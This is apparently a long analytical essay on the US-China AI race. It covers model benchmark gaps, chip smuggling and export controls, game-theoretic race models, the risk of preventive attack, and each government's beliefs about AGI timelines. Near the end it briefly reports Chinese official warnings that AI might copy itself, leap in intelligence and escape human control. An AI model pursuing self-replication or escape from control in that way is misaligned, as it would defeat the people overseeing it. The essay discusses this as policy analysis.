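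Stanford's 2026 AI Index found a gap of 2.7 per cent between US and Chinese models, measured in performance rather than time, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance report finds* (2026). If both countries' models score close to the maximum, such a small difference could still represent many months of work.

The gap can also vary widely between skills. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which it considered comparable to the best American models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). But in a joint US-UK test of cyberattack ability, K3 scored 32.2 per cent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The same month, Ion Stoica, a co-founder of the model-ranking platform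 Arena, gave his personal judgement that open models might be only two to three months behind. An unnamed Anthropic executive, also giving a personal judgement, put Chinese competitors six to 12 months behind Anthropic, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网 in *中国AI只差两三个月”，硅谷坐不住了* (2026).

People using the same scores can get different estimates of the lag. Companies release models weeks or months apart, so a Chinese model's score rarely matches an American model's exactly. As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, measuring from the American model with the next higher score understates the lag, and measuring from the one with the next lower score overstates it. Fitting a smooth line through each country's results avoids both errors.

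Alvin Graylin, a technology executive who spent 35 years working with China, treats the shrinking gap between the best American and Chinese models as evidence against controls. He writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026) that the gap fell from 12–14 months to two or three while the United States was tightening its rules. But the gap might have narrowed faster without the controls, and Chinese companies had many more American chips than the rules were meant to allow. Comparing each country's best model also leaves out how many copies each country can run, which a chip shortage might affect most.

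### Smuggled and rented chips

In December 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, had ended up in China. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) explain in *No Red Flags* that factories ship far more chips than known data centres outside China have installed. Trade statistics also suggest this diversion, as the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China.

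That ratio alone doesn't prove smuggling. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it first ships them, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia appears only in China's figures. The category also includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. Prices are stronger evidence, because servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which Nanos and colleagues think only AI servers could explain. They estimate the trade visible in public data at about $11 billion or more in 2026. Their larger estimate relies partly on private sources, so outsiders can't fully check it.

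Chinese companies could also legally rent restricted chips in other countries. In August, a US agency was mapping these arrangements after Kimi K3 drew attention to them (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). Since 19 November, a rule has required a licence to supply chips to data centres anywhere in the world that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It also requires licences for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

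Ending a chip rental contract can affect a race within months, whereas restricting chipmaking equipment mostly affects factories that would have opened years later. A government that expects transformative AI soon therefore has more reason to restrict rentals. One that expects it much later might prefer to allow them, because a company that rents American chips has less need for Chinese ones and the United States can still cut off its access.

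### How soon China could supply itself

China was trying to make its own chips before the controls began. Beijing has put billions of dollars into the industry through a national fund since 2014, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025). The controls are therefore responsible only for whatever they added to that effort.

Most of the evidence on Chinese output is indirect. One participant in the forum debate cited an industry forecast that China would spend $38 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2025, compared with about $70 billion for the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan together. Some of that equipment makes ordinary chips, so the figure is weak evidence about AI chips. Graylin puts Chinese alternatives one to two generations behind the best Western products. Another participant noted that DeepSeek had spent much of 2025 trying and failing to train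 a model on Huawei's chips. But by February 2026, Brookings reported that the Chinese company Zhipu had produced a strong coding model using only domestic chips. Chinese chips are therefore good enough to produce a strong coding model, but this isn't evidence that China can make enough of them.

New factories also take time. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, announced its Arizona factory in 2020 and took five years to produce the first chips there, even though it already had the necessary equipment and experience. China still has to develop some of that equipment. The commenter who works on chip policy thought China was unlikely to catch up much before 2035. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, considers the United States very likely to lead if AI research is fully automated by 2027. If that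 happens in 2035, it gives China a substantial chance of leading, especially if China makes its own advanced chips by then. For 2045, it rates the two countries about equal.

Recent sales policy has partly tested whether access to American chips keeps China dependent on them. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, which is less powerful than its best, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds (ABC News, 2026, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*). China then required its companies to seek permission to buy it. Graylin reported in spring 2026 that, judging by remarks from the US commerce secretary, nobody had yet sold one there. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* argues that Beijing wants both American chips and its own chip industry, so selling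 it American chips won't stop it from replacing them with Chinese ones.

That weakens the case for loosening controls in 2026, but the original 2022 controls may still have done harm by convincing Beijing that it could never rely on American supplies. Later sales may not change its mind.

### A break-even horizon

A simple calculation shows how the horizon can reverse the verdict. All its inputs are illustrative. Suppose controls add g months to the American lead each year until China can supply itself, which takes s years. After that, they cost the United States c months a year, because China's chip industry is larger than it would otherwise have been and American chipmakers have had less revenue to spend on research. The net effect on the lead reaches zero at a horizon of:

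s × (1 + g/c)

With g = 2, s = 6 and c = 3, that is ten years. The loss ends, however, once China would have become self-sufficient even without controls. The table shows the net change in the American lead for two assumptions about when that would have happened:

| Years until the race ends | Self-sufficient in year 8 without controls | Self-sufficient in year 14 without controls |
|---|---|---|
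| 2 | +4 months | +4 months |
| 6 | +12 months | +12 months |
| 10 | +6 months | 0 |
| 14 | +6 months | −12 months |
| 20 | +6 months | −12 months |

In the first column, the controls bring China's self-sufficiency in chips forward by two years and never reduce the lead on net. They would have to bring it forward by more than four years to do that. If Beijing would have built the industry almost as fast without the controls, a distant horizon is therefore a much weaker argument against them.

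Export controls help most if the race ends just as China becomes self-sufficient in chips. If the race ends in a year, they gain only two months, though that could decide a close race. Leaks make controls worse over a longer horizon. If smuggling and rentals halve the annual gain but Beijing invests just as much in its own chips, the break-even horizon falls from ten years to eight.

The calculation also assumes that a country keeps any lead it gains. If copying instead erodes leads at a rate of 30 per cent a year, the net effect turns negative after about seven and a half years in both columns.

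The annual loss, c, is the most doubtful input. Without controls, Chinese companies could have kept buying from Nvidia, so a domestic industry speeds them up only if it provides more or cheaper chips than Nvidia would have. If it doesn't, c is zero, and the controls eventually stop helping but never shorten the lead. American companies would still have lost sales, and the government its leverage.

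A government could try to save that leverage by selling chips now and cutting off supplies near the end. Under the assumptions in the second column, controls that start in year 8 of a ten-year race add four months to the lead, while controls that start today add nothing. But if the race ends in year 3, controls that start today add six months, and a government that waited gains nothing. Waiting also lets China stockpile chips. Delayed controls suit a government that can tell when the race is two years from its end.

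### Effects on cooperation

Export controls can also change the chances of an agreement between the two countries, which could matter more than a few months' lead whether transformative AI is near or distant.

Graylin argues that disputes over chips close diplomatic channels that the United States and China need for talks on AI safety. The United States announced its November rule the same week Trump was due to visit China, and officials were preparing for a possible Chinese response, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). The forum post goes further, arguing that if AI takes off very soon, preventing a loss of control probably requires global cooperation, so fighting over hardware does net harm. On that view, controls could be a mistake on the short timelines where they seem most useful.

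The United States could instead offer to relax controls in return for limits on dangerous development. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that the controls are worth much in a negotiation; one reason is that smuggling makes them hard to enforce. China's reluctance to buy H200s also suggests this, although it might be more interested in Nvidia's best chips. The offer would become less valuable to China as its own chips improved, so it would be worth most early on.

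However, a gap in computing power can make an agreement easier to keep. In Gan's model, a follower takes 12 months to catch up with a paused leader, but only 4.4 months if it has as much computing power as the leader. Controls that preserve the gap give the leader longer to respond to a breach, though China may see little reason to sign an agreement that keeps it behind.

Enforcing export controls could also help treaty inspectors. An expert quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Export controls backfire* believes technology for verifying a chip's location could reduce smuggling to negligible levels. Inspectors could use the same technology to find undeclared data centres. Without it, controls may make inspection harder, because companies that bought smuggled chips have already learned to hide them.

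## When racers disagree about how near the finish is

Competitors, like forecasters, can disagree widely about when transformative AI will arrive. A company that expects it in two years has reasons to hurry that a rival expecting it in thirty years does not. Convincing the rival that transformative AI is near may lead it to hurry too, or to become interested in an agreement.

### Two companies with different horizons

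Han and colleagues give both racers the same horizon, so the following is a new calculation from their payoffs. It uses the earlier values: B = 10,000, b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5, p_r = 0.6 and p_fo = 0.1. Company X expects the race to take 100 rounds, and company Y expects a million. The table shows what each thinks it would earn per round:

| Own choice and rival's choice | X, expecting 100 rounds | Y, expecting a million |
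|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 51.0 | 1.005 |
| Unsafe, rival safe | 60.9 | 0.870 |
| Safe, rival unsafe | 0.84 | 0.840 |
| Both unsafe | 30.8 | 0.795 |

Neither racer's best choice depends on what the other does. X does better by skipping precautions and expects 60.9 per round, while Y does better by taking them.

If the finish really is 100 rounds away, Y loses the prize and earns 0.84, which is 97 per cent less than the 30.8 it could have earned by cutting corners too. If the finish is a million rounds away, X earns 0.87, which is 13 per cent less than the 1.005 it could have earned by being careful. A company that isn't sure of the distance may therefore prefer to act as if the finish were near.

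Now suppose someone convinces Y that only 100 rounds remain. Y becomes less careful, so both companies cut corners and expect 30.8 per round. But X now has a reason to accept limits, because an agreement to be safe would raise each company's payoff to 51. Before Y was persuaded, the same agreement would have lowered X's payoff from 60.9 to 51.

X has no reason to do the persuading itself, because it would end up with 51 at best. In this example, it would want an early agreement only if it thought the chance of Y changing its mind anyway was above about one in three.

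For a regulator that wants to prevent disasters, persuading Y is a risk, because both companies will be unsafe if no working agreement follows. If the finish is 100 rounds away and the two companies' disasters are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 60 per cent while only X is unsafe and 84 per cent once both are. Persuading Y therefore lowers the risk only if the chance of a working agreement is above about 29 per cent. Without an agreement, the companies' combined payoff is still about 62 per round, so the additional risk falls mainly on outsiders.

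These results depend on averaging payoffs per round. If the companies cared about total payoffs instead, and Y stayed safe, X would expect about 5,100 from staying safe and 4,060 from cutting corners. Y would stay safe because it believes the finish is distant, and X would stay safe too if it knew that Y would. Convincing Y that the finish was near would still be risky, because each company would then do best to match the other's choice, and both could end up unsafe.

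### What each measure does before and after

The same payoffs show how three kinds of measure would work before and after Y changes its mind:

| Measure | Y expects a million rounds | Y expects 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for unsafe development | More than 9.9 per round makes X safe, and Y is safe anyway | More than 9.9 keeps both safe if each trusts the other; without trust, it takes about 30 |
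| Telling customers who is unsafe | X stays unsafe | Both stay unsafe |
| Letting the companies inspect each other | Y stays safe, unless X's haste changes its mind about the distance | Helps them keep an agreement |
| Convincing both that the finish is far | X becomes safe | Both become safe |

Fines are cheapest before Y changes its mind, because the regulator has to deter only X. Y should also support them, since it would never pay a fine and would earn slightly more if X were careful. X would oppose them, at least until Y started cutting corners too.

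Inspections become more useful afterwards. With a fine of 20 per round, a company that expects 100 rounds gets 51 from being safe and 40.9 from being unsafe if its rival is safe. If its rival is unsafe, it gets 0.84 from being safe and 10.8 from being unsafe. Each company therefore wants to match the other, and inspections can assure both that the other is being safe.

But inspections can also do harm. Suppose Y expects 20,000 rounds, which is in the range where matching the rival is best even without a fine. Y is careful as long as it believes X is careful. If inspectors reveal that X is cutting corners, Y will cut them too, because that earns it 0.94 per round instead of 0.84. Y does this even though it still expects 20,000 rounds.

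Convincing both companies that the finish is far helps only while they believe it. If it is false, they may find out during the race, when they have less time to reach any agreement. Han and colleagues suggest that rhetoric about how close AGI is could strongly influence a race, but they leave studying this to future work.

### Knowing how strong a rival is

Uncertainty about a rival's capability is different from disagreement about how near the finish is. Two countries might know that one is six months ahead and still disagree by twenty years about when transformative AI will arrive. Inspectors can help establish who is ahead by testing models and counting chips, but they can't settle the disagreement about timing, because people can extrapolate differently from the same test results.

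Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, studied the first question. They extended the model by Armstrong and colleagues so that luck can help decide the winner. A state's performance k is its capability minus its safety level, and it wins against a rival with performance k′ with probability:

e^(mk) / (e^(mk) + e^(mk′))

They call m decisiveness. If a state leads by 0.1 in performance, its chance of winning is 62 per cent when m = 5 and 88 per cent when m = 20. As m grows without limit, the better performer always wins, as in the original model.

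Emery-Xu and colleagues compared races in which no state knows any capability, each knows only its own, or each knows both. When states learn that the gap between them is wide, they relax, because cutting corners would hardly change the result. When they learn that they are close, they cut corners drastically. The first effect is stronger at low decisiveness, so publishing capabilities makes the race safer, but at high decisiveness it can make the race more dangerous. In one example, with enmity of 0.9, publishing becomes harmful once decisiveness (m) passes about 6.

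The risk of disaster is never higher when developers don't know their own capability than when they do. In the same example, if the better performer always wins, their formulas give a 20 per cent risk of disaster when states know nothing and about 49 per cent when each knows its own capability. Also telling them each other's capabilities barely changes the risk. But a regulator could hardly keep developers from knowing how good they are, so the practical choice is whether to publish what each already knows about itself.

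Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the results with Cold War races. In 1957, Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately thought the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. The United States built its own as fast as it could instead of giving up. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information might have prevented that build-up.

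Public information had the opposite effect in the space race. The United States gave its satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, then hurried and launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, kept its nuclear weapons programme hidden, and no rival began a race. These cases fit the theory, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations, and the cases differed in many ways besides what each side knew.

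The history of the atomic bomb is more relevant to the question of how far away the finish is. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could say when one might be ready. American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results at the time. By 1942, the United States could forecast the remaining time fairly accurately. It greatly increased spending, which reached 0.4 per cent of national income by 1944, and spent relatively less on safety.

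Emery-Xu and colleagues think states that expect rapid progress probably also believe the race is decisive, so they warn that unfounded hype about fast progress could make states take more risks. But a state can hold one belief without the other. It might expect transformative AI next year and think luck will decide who gets it, or expect it in thirty years and think today's leader is sure to win.

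In their model, both states know the value of m. They suggest that later work could give states private beliefs about m, since a state that thinks its rival considers the race decisive might cut corners even if it disagrees. That extension would be close to a model of disagreement about how near the finish is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models a moratorium on superintelligence as a single choice by two players, also leaves different beliefs about how much harm misaligned AI would do to future work. None of the race models discussed here lets competitors expect different dates.

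### Perceived gains and perceived risks

RAND researchers have modelled how countries weigh the advantage of arriving first against the danger of haste. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, assume that two countries each choose between a baseline pace and a faster, riskier one. Exactly one country gets AGI first. If either has chosen the faster pace, both pay an expected cost c for the danger. Let G be the first country's advantage over the second, and x the chance that a country at the baseline pace beats one that accelerates. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when:

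(0.5 − x) × G > c

The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating while its rival doesn't. If c is larger than that gain, the countries are in a coordination game, where both pacing and racing can last.

Suppose arriving first is worth 110 and arriving second 10, and a country that accelerates alone has an 80 per cent chance of being first. The expected gain from accelerating alone is then 30, before the cost of the danger. The payoffs for an expected cost of 20 and one of 40 are:

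| Own choice and rival's choice | Cost of danger is 20 | Cost of danger is 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both baseline | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerate, rival baseline | 70 | 50 |
| Baseline, rival accelerates | 10 | −10 |
| Both accelerate | 40 | 20 |

With a loss of 20, each country accelerates regardless of what the other does, but with a loss of 40, each prefers the baseline pace if it expects the other to choose it too. Abraham and colleagues conclude that a shared belief in serious danger can make cooperation stable if the countries can verify each other's behavior.

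They assume that both countries perceive the same gains and risks, and leave differing perceptions to later work. Judging by the table, convincing only one country of the danger would change nothing. If one country puts the loss at 20 and the other at 40, the first accelerates whatever the other does. The second expects this and accelerates too, because it prefers 20 to −10. The more careful country differs from company Y in the earlier example, which stays safe beside an unsafe rival, because the country suffers the full loss if its rival accelerates.

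Even at a cost of 40, a country accelerates if it is sure its rival will. Tan assumes this certainty, which explains the more pessimistic result described earlier.

Abraham and colleagues also let AGI arrive at an uncertain time. In each round there is a fixed chance that it appears, and otherwise the countries earn income from ordinary AI. If N is the expected number of rounds and countries keep to one strategy throughout, their condition for the baseline pace to be stable becomes:

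((0.5 − x) × G − c) / (N − 1) < C − F

Abraham and colleagues emphasise that a distant finish can help cooperation, because income in the meantime then matters more than the prize. Suppose the cost is 20 and a country earns 0.5 more per round when both countries keep to the baseline pace than when it accelerates alone. Cooperation is then stable if the countries expect to wait more than 21 rounds for the finish.

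The same formula can give the opposite result. Suppose the cost is 40, but a country that accelerates alone earns 0.5 more per round in the meantime. Cooperation is then stable only if the countries expect to wait less than 21 rounds. With a longer wait, the extra income outweighs the distant danger. This may describe the current market better, if faster developers attract more customers. A rival that already takes the danger seriously might become more cautious on learning that AGI is near, while one that dismisses the danger would race harder.

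Here too, a threat of permanent retaliation works better with a longer horizon. Suppose the cost is 5, and income per round is 1 if both countries hold back, 1.5 for a country that accelerates alone, and 0.5 if both accelerate. By the formula in Abraham and colleagues' report, cooperation lasts if a country expects at least about five more rounds. If one country expects 50 rounds and the other expects three, the second will break a pact that the first considers safe, so how long the pact lasts depends on the country with the shorter horizon.

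All this assumes that acceleration affects who gets AGI first but not when it arrives, and that its chance of arriving is the same in every round. Repetition doesn't always help, either. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper on the United States and China, models a one-round game that ends in mutual sabotage, although cooperation would bring the highest growth. Root finds that repeated play, powerful new weapons and the possibility of a first strike each increase instability, and that only accumulating risks to both countries might create conditions for cooperation.

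### When a state might attack

A state that fears losing the race could attack its rival's programme instead of speeding up its own. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), asked when the prospect of AGI might lead to such an attack. In RAND's later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, they judge war unlikely in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

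According to the passages quoted in the newsletter Import AI, war is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, expect rapid change, and think that whoever gets AGI first will stay ahead. A belief that AGI is near is therefore only part of the motive. A leader who expects AGI next year but thinks others will soon copy it has little reason to start a war.

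Burdette and Demelash identify four considerations: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, how much harm it would bring on the attacker, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable anyway. An attack is most tempting when a state expects to become vulnerable to a hostile rival and believes that force can prevent this without too much harm to itself.

The length of the race affects how well an attack would work. Bombing data centres might set a rival back by a year, which could decide a two-year race but would matter little in a twenty-year one. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a similar result from Bas and Coe's model of nuclear programmes, in which a rival's estimated time to completion predicts preventive war better than the existence of its programme does.

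Suppose company Y in the earlier example could remove X and then develop safely alone. It would get the whole prize and the whole market, or 103 per round in a 100-round race, which is 72 more than it gets when both cut corners. If Y expects a million rounds, the gain from removing X is only about 2.2 per round. Convincing Y that the finish is near therefore makes an attack about 33 times as valuable, before counting Y's losses from the attack. Between nuclear powers, those losses could be enormous, which is one reason to expect war to remain unlikely.

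Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect rivals to answer any aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage, and compare the resulting deterrence to nuclear deterrence. This doesn't directly contradict Burdette and Demelash, because a state might sabotage a data centre with a cyberattack without starting a war. But the threat of sabotage deters a state only if it expects its rivals to care enough to act, and a rival that thinks AGI is decades away may see no reason to take the risk.

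Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game about the AI race in which teams playing governments that are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI. The game's developers have become more concerned about this over time. But players don't bear the costs of a real war, so the game is better evidence of how an attack might come about than of how likely one is.

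### What to tell a sceptical rival

Import AI describes a dilemma for people who advise governments. Explaining how powerful AI may become could make leaders more willing to attack, but keeping quiet will leave them unprepared, and they may learn the same thing later, in a crisis.

Experts disagree about whether a faster, more transparent race would be safer. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger lies in a long period before AGI when states can't judge each other's capabilities and intentions. She thinks speed and transparency might give states shared expectations and so prevent miscalculation. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed is already making developers cut corners, and that the consequences will grow as AI improves.

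They are partly discussing different dangers. Shared expectations might prevent a war that starts by mistake, but in the example of X and Y, both companies became less careful because they both believed the finish was near. Agreement could also make deliberate war more likely if both sides come to believe that the winner will dominate the loser.

*Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* describes another way disagreement can lead to conflict, when what one side considers reasonable hedging looks like aggression to the other. A country that expects AGI soon might build guarded data centres and stop publishing research. A rival that thinks AGI is decades away may see little commercial reason for such haste and suspect a military plan. A country can therefore alarm its rival even if it says nothing about when it expects AGI.

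The effect of a warning depends on which beliefs it changes. A warning that AGI is near and will let the winner rule the world encourages both racing and attacks on rivals. It is safer to warn that AGI is near and dangerous to everyone, but a state that fears disaster might still sabotage a rival it considers reckless.

In the same collection, James Fearon argues against believing in total victory. He contends that AGI is unlikely to let a country destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear weapons in a first strike or build a perfect defence against them. Nobody could test such an attack realistically, and the defender could use decoys, change its procedures or find other ways to deliver its weapons. If leaders accept this, they have less reason to attack when the finish is near. Karl Mueller cautions that leaders act on their beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are correct. To discourage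 an attack, he suggests protecting AI facilities, threatening retaliation and rewarding restraint. Threats work poorly against covert sabotage, because the victim may not know whom to punish.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prepare to withstand a rival's AI-enabled military advances instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. This preparation would make coming second less disastrous, which reduces the gain from accelerating in Abraham and colleagues' model. The strategy also doesn't require rivals to agree on when transformative AI will arrive.

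Some bargains may be easier to reach while racers disagree about how near the finish is. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which a leader shares other technical discoveries with a follower that agrees not to pursue one technology. Whether such a pact can work depends partly on the size of the gap between them. A follower that thinks the technology is decades away will think it is giving up little, so it might accept little in return. If it later decides the technology is closer, it will regret those terms and have more reason to cheat. The leader would therefore need to arrange inspections at the start, while the follower still sees little reason to object.

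## What the United States and China appear to believe

The evidence suggests that the Chinese government expects AGI later than the leading American AI companies do, if it has a settled expectation at all. Many people in Washington nevertheless assume that China expects AGI soon and is racing to build it. Several Chinese companies have made AGI their stated goal, and in 2026 official Chinese warnings about AI became much stronger. The American government is divided, and its officials often sound less sure than the American companies do that AGI is near.

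Actions are usually better evidence of a country's beliefs than statements, because talk of a race can attract money or weaken regulation. But actions can mislead too, since a country that can't buy enough chips will build fewer data centres whatever it believes.

### How short horizons reached Washington

American fears of losing an AI race date from 2017, when China's State Council set a goal for China to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces what followed. In 2021, a national commission under Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for more military spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration introduced its chip controls the next year, a month before ChatGPT appeared. After that, three ideas became popular in policy circles: that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and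 would give lasting dominance to the first country to get it.

Only the first of these beliefs is about the horizon, but the third makes it urgent. If a rival could copy AGI within months, coming second would matter little. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) gives a typical version of the fear, warning that America's economic and military dominance would "evaporate" if China gained a decisive advantage in AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) recounts that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

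President Trump's officials kept the idea of a race but disagreed about its finish. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then in charge of White House AI policy, said that winning meant a world that runs on American technology. That kind of race has no finish date that could be near or far. Trump told reporters in September 2026 that "Whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

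The US government's actions are just as mixed. It allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China, which would be odd if it expected the race to be decided within a few years, but in November 2026 it tightened the rules on renting more advanced chips abroad. Rendall and colleagues also take the H200 sales as a sign that the United States has not consistently acted as if it were racing.

Leading American AI companies predict rapid progress and are spending heavily. In January, Dario Amodei predicted that AI might do most or all of a software engineer's work within six to twelve months. Sam Altman's target for fully automated AI research at OpenAI is 2028. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced a combined $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Spending on this scale is hard to explain if a company expects progress to stop, but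 it doesn't prove that the company expects AGI, since data centres also serve ordinary customers.

The companies also have reasons to exaggerate what China is doing. Transformer reports that in 2017 Altman warned US intelligence officials of a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI and argued that OpenAI would need billions from the government to compete. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Opponents of California's SB 1047 likewise warned that the bill would let China take the lead.

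Western researchers take rapid progress seriously but don't agree on when transformative AI will arrive. Of the 25 whom Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025, 20 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. All five companies the study counted as frontier labs were American-owned, so its results can't show whether Chinese researchers expect transformative AI later.

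### What the Chinese government has written and done

In its 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, the Chinese government promises to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". Transformer considers this wording cautious and notes that the Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI". In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab says she thinks that translation no longer fits, because the plan mentions general-purpose models separately and so its writers probably meant something more ambitious. That seems right, but a promise to explore pathways is modest, and the plan's executive summary does not mention AGI.

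Other policies are mostly about using AI. The AI+ initiative, the government's main programme for spreading AI through the economy, doesn't mention AGI. In April 2025, the newsletter ChinaTalk staged a debate between a believer and a sceptic over whether China was racing for AGI, and judged the sceptic's case stronger. One of the sceptic's examples was a funding round in which the industry ministry listed AGI alongside the metaverse. The projects were meant to build data centres with 1,024 chips, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

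Beijing has also been willing to slow its own companies. Baidu demonstrated a chatbot in March 2023 but waited months for permission to release it publicly. More recently, the government limited imports of H200 chips, giving up computing power now to protect Chinese chipmakers that may need many years to catch up. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke in November of "a paucity of orders" for the chip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

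Beijing's limit on H200s is probably the best evidence that it expects a long race. A government that expected the race to be decided within two years would have little use for a domestic chip industry that would take ten years to mature. But the limit may only reflect officials' fear that Washington will cut off supplies again, and smuggled and rented chips made the H200 easier to turn down.

Official Chinese warnings about AI have become more specific each year. The Straits Times (2026), in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, describes a September 2024 safety framework in which regulators could not rule out that future AI might copy itself and compete with humans for control. A year later, they added the possibility of a sudden "leap" in intelligence. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that the next version includes a warning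 that AI may show a self-accelerating trend. In July 2026, President Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control".

The strongest warning came in November, in an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. It describes an "intelligence explosion" in which AI might pursue aims that people never intended and put humanity's survival at risk, but it doesn't call for slowing down. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, considers the essay the strongest statement about existential risk that any outlet of such authority has published, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Other readers take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and some Chinese readers understand the phrase translated as "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as an "intelligence burst".

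The Chinese government can sincerely warn that AI could escape control and still think the danger is decades away. On the present evidence, it agrees with worried American researchers more about the danger than about when it might arrive.

### Chinese companies and researchers

Some Chinese company leaders sound much like their American counterparts. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has said "Our destination is AGI", and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, describes AGI as the company's ultimate goal. But Robin Li of Baidu thought the best models were still far from AGI. ChinaTalk had collected these statements by early 2025. By November 2026, Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist was calling recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

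Jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies are starting to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If so, they may expect AGI fairly soon without expecting it to give the winner a decisive advantage, and a company that thinks of AGI as a very good product can tolerate coming second.

Chinese companies spend far less than American ones. In early 2025, Alibaba promised about $52 billion over three years for computing infrastructure, or roughly $17.5 billion a year, while Amazon invested $77.8 billion in 2024. The believer in ChinaTalk's debate blamed the chip shortage, arguing that Chinese companies would build huge clusters if they could. The sceptic replied that China had added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but had scattered them among small data centres, many of them underused. The scattered chips are stronger evidence of what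 China believes than the low spending is, because gathering them would not have required more imports. These figures are nearly two years old, and ChinaTalk warned that the situation could change.

Many prominent Chinese scientists think AGI will need a body. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University describes three stages, in which language models interact with people, then AI agents interact with a virtual world, and finally robots interact with the physical world. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, also considers robotics crucial. Robots can't practise in the real world as fast as software can rewrite itself, so people who hold this view tend to expect AGI to take longer.

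Qian suspects that the chip shortage helped make this theory popular. A path to AGI that depends on factories and robots suits a country with plenty of both but too few chips, just as a path that depends on software and enormous data centres suits the United States. Chinese expectations might therefore move closer to American ones as chips become easier to get.

Some Chinese researchers want a slower pace. In an interview with People's Daily (2026), the Communist Party's main newspaper, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences warned against an AI arms race. He said it would be better to slow down a little and make safety solid. An English version appeared as China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026). The interview's publication in a party newspaper suggests that the party tolerates such arguments, but it doesn't show that the party has adopted them.

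### A different race, or one that is harder to see

On one reading, China is competing to put AI to use. Brookings describes Chinese developers racing to make models cheaper, spread them around the world and build them into cars, phones and robots. Sheehan told Transformer that party leaders have long asked what AI can do for their economic, political and social goals "five years from now". This reading explains the small clusters, the AI+ initiative and the limits on imported chips.

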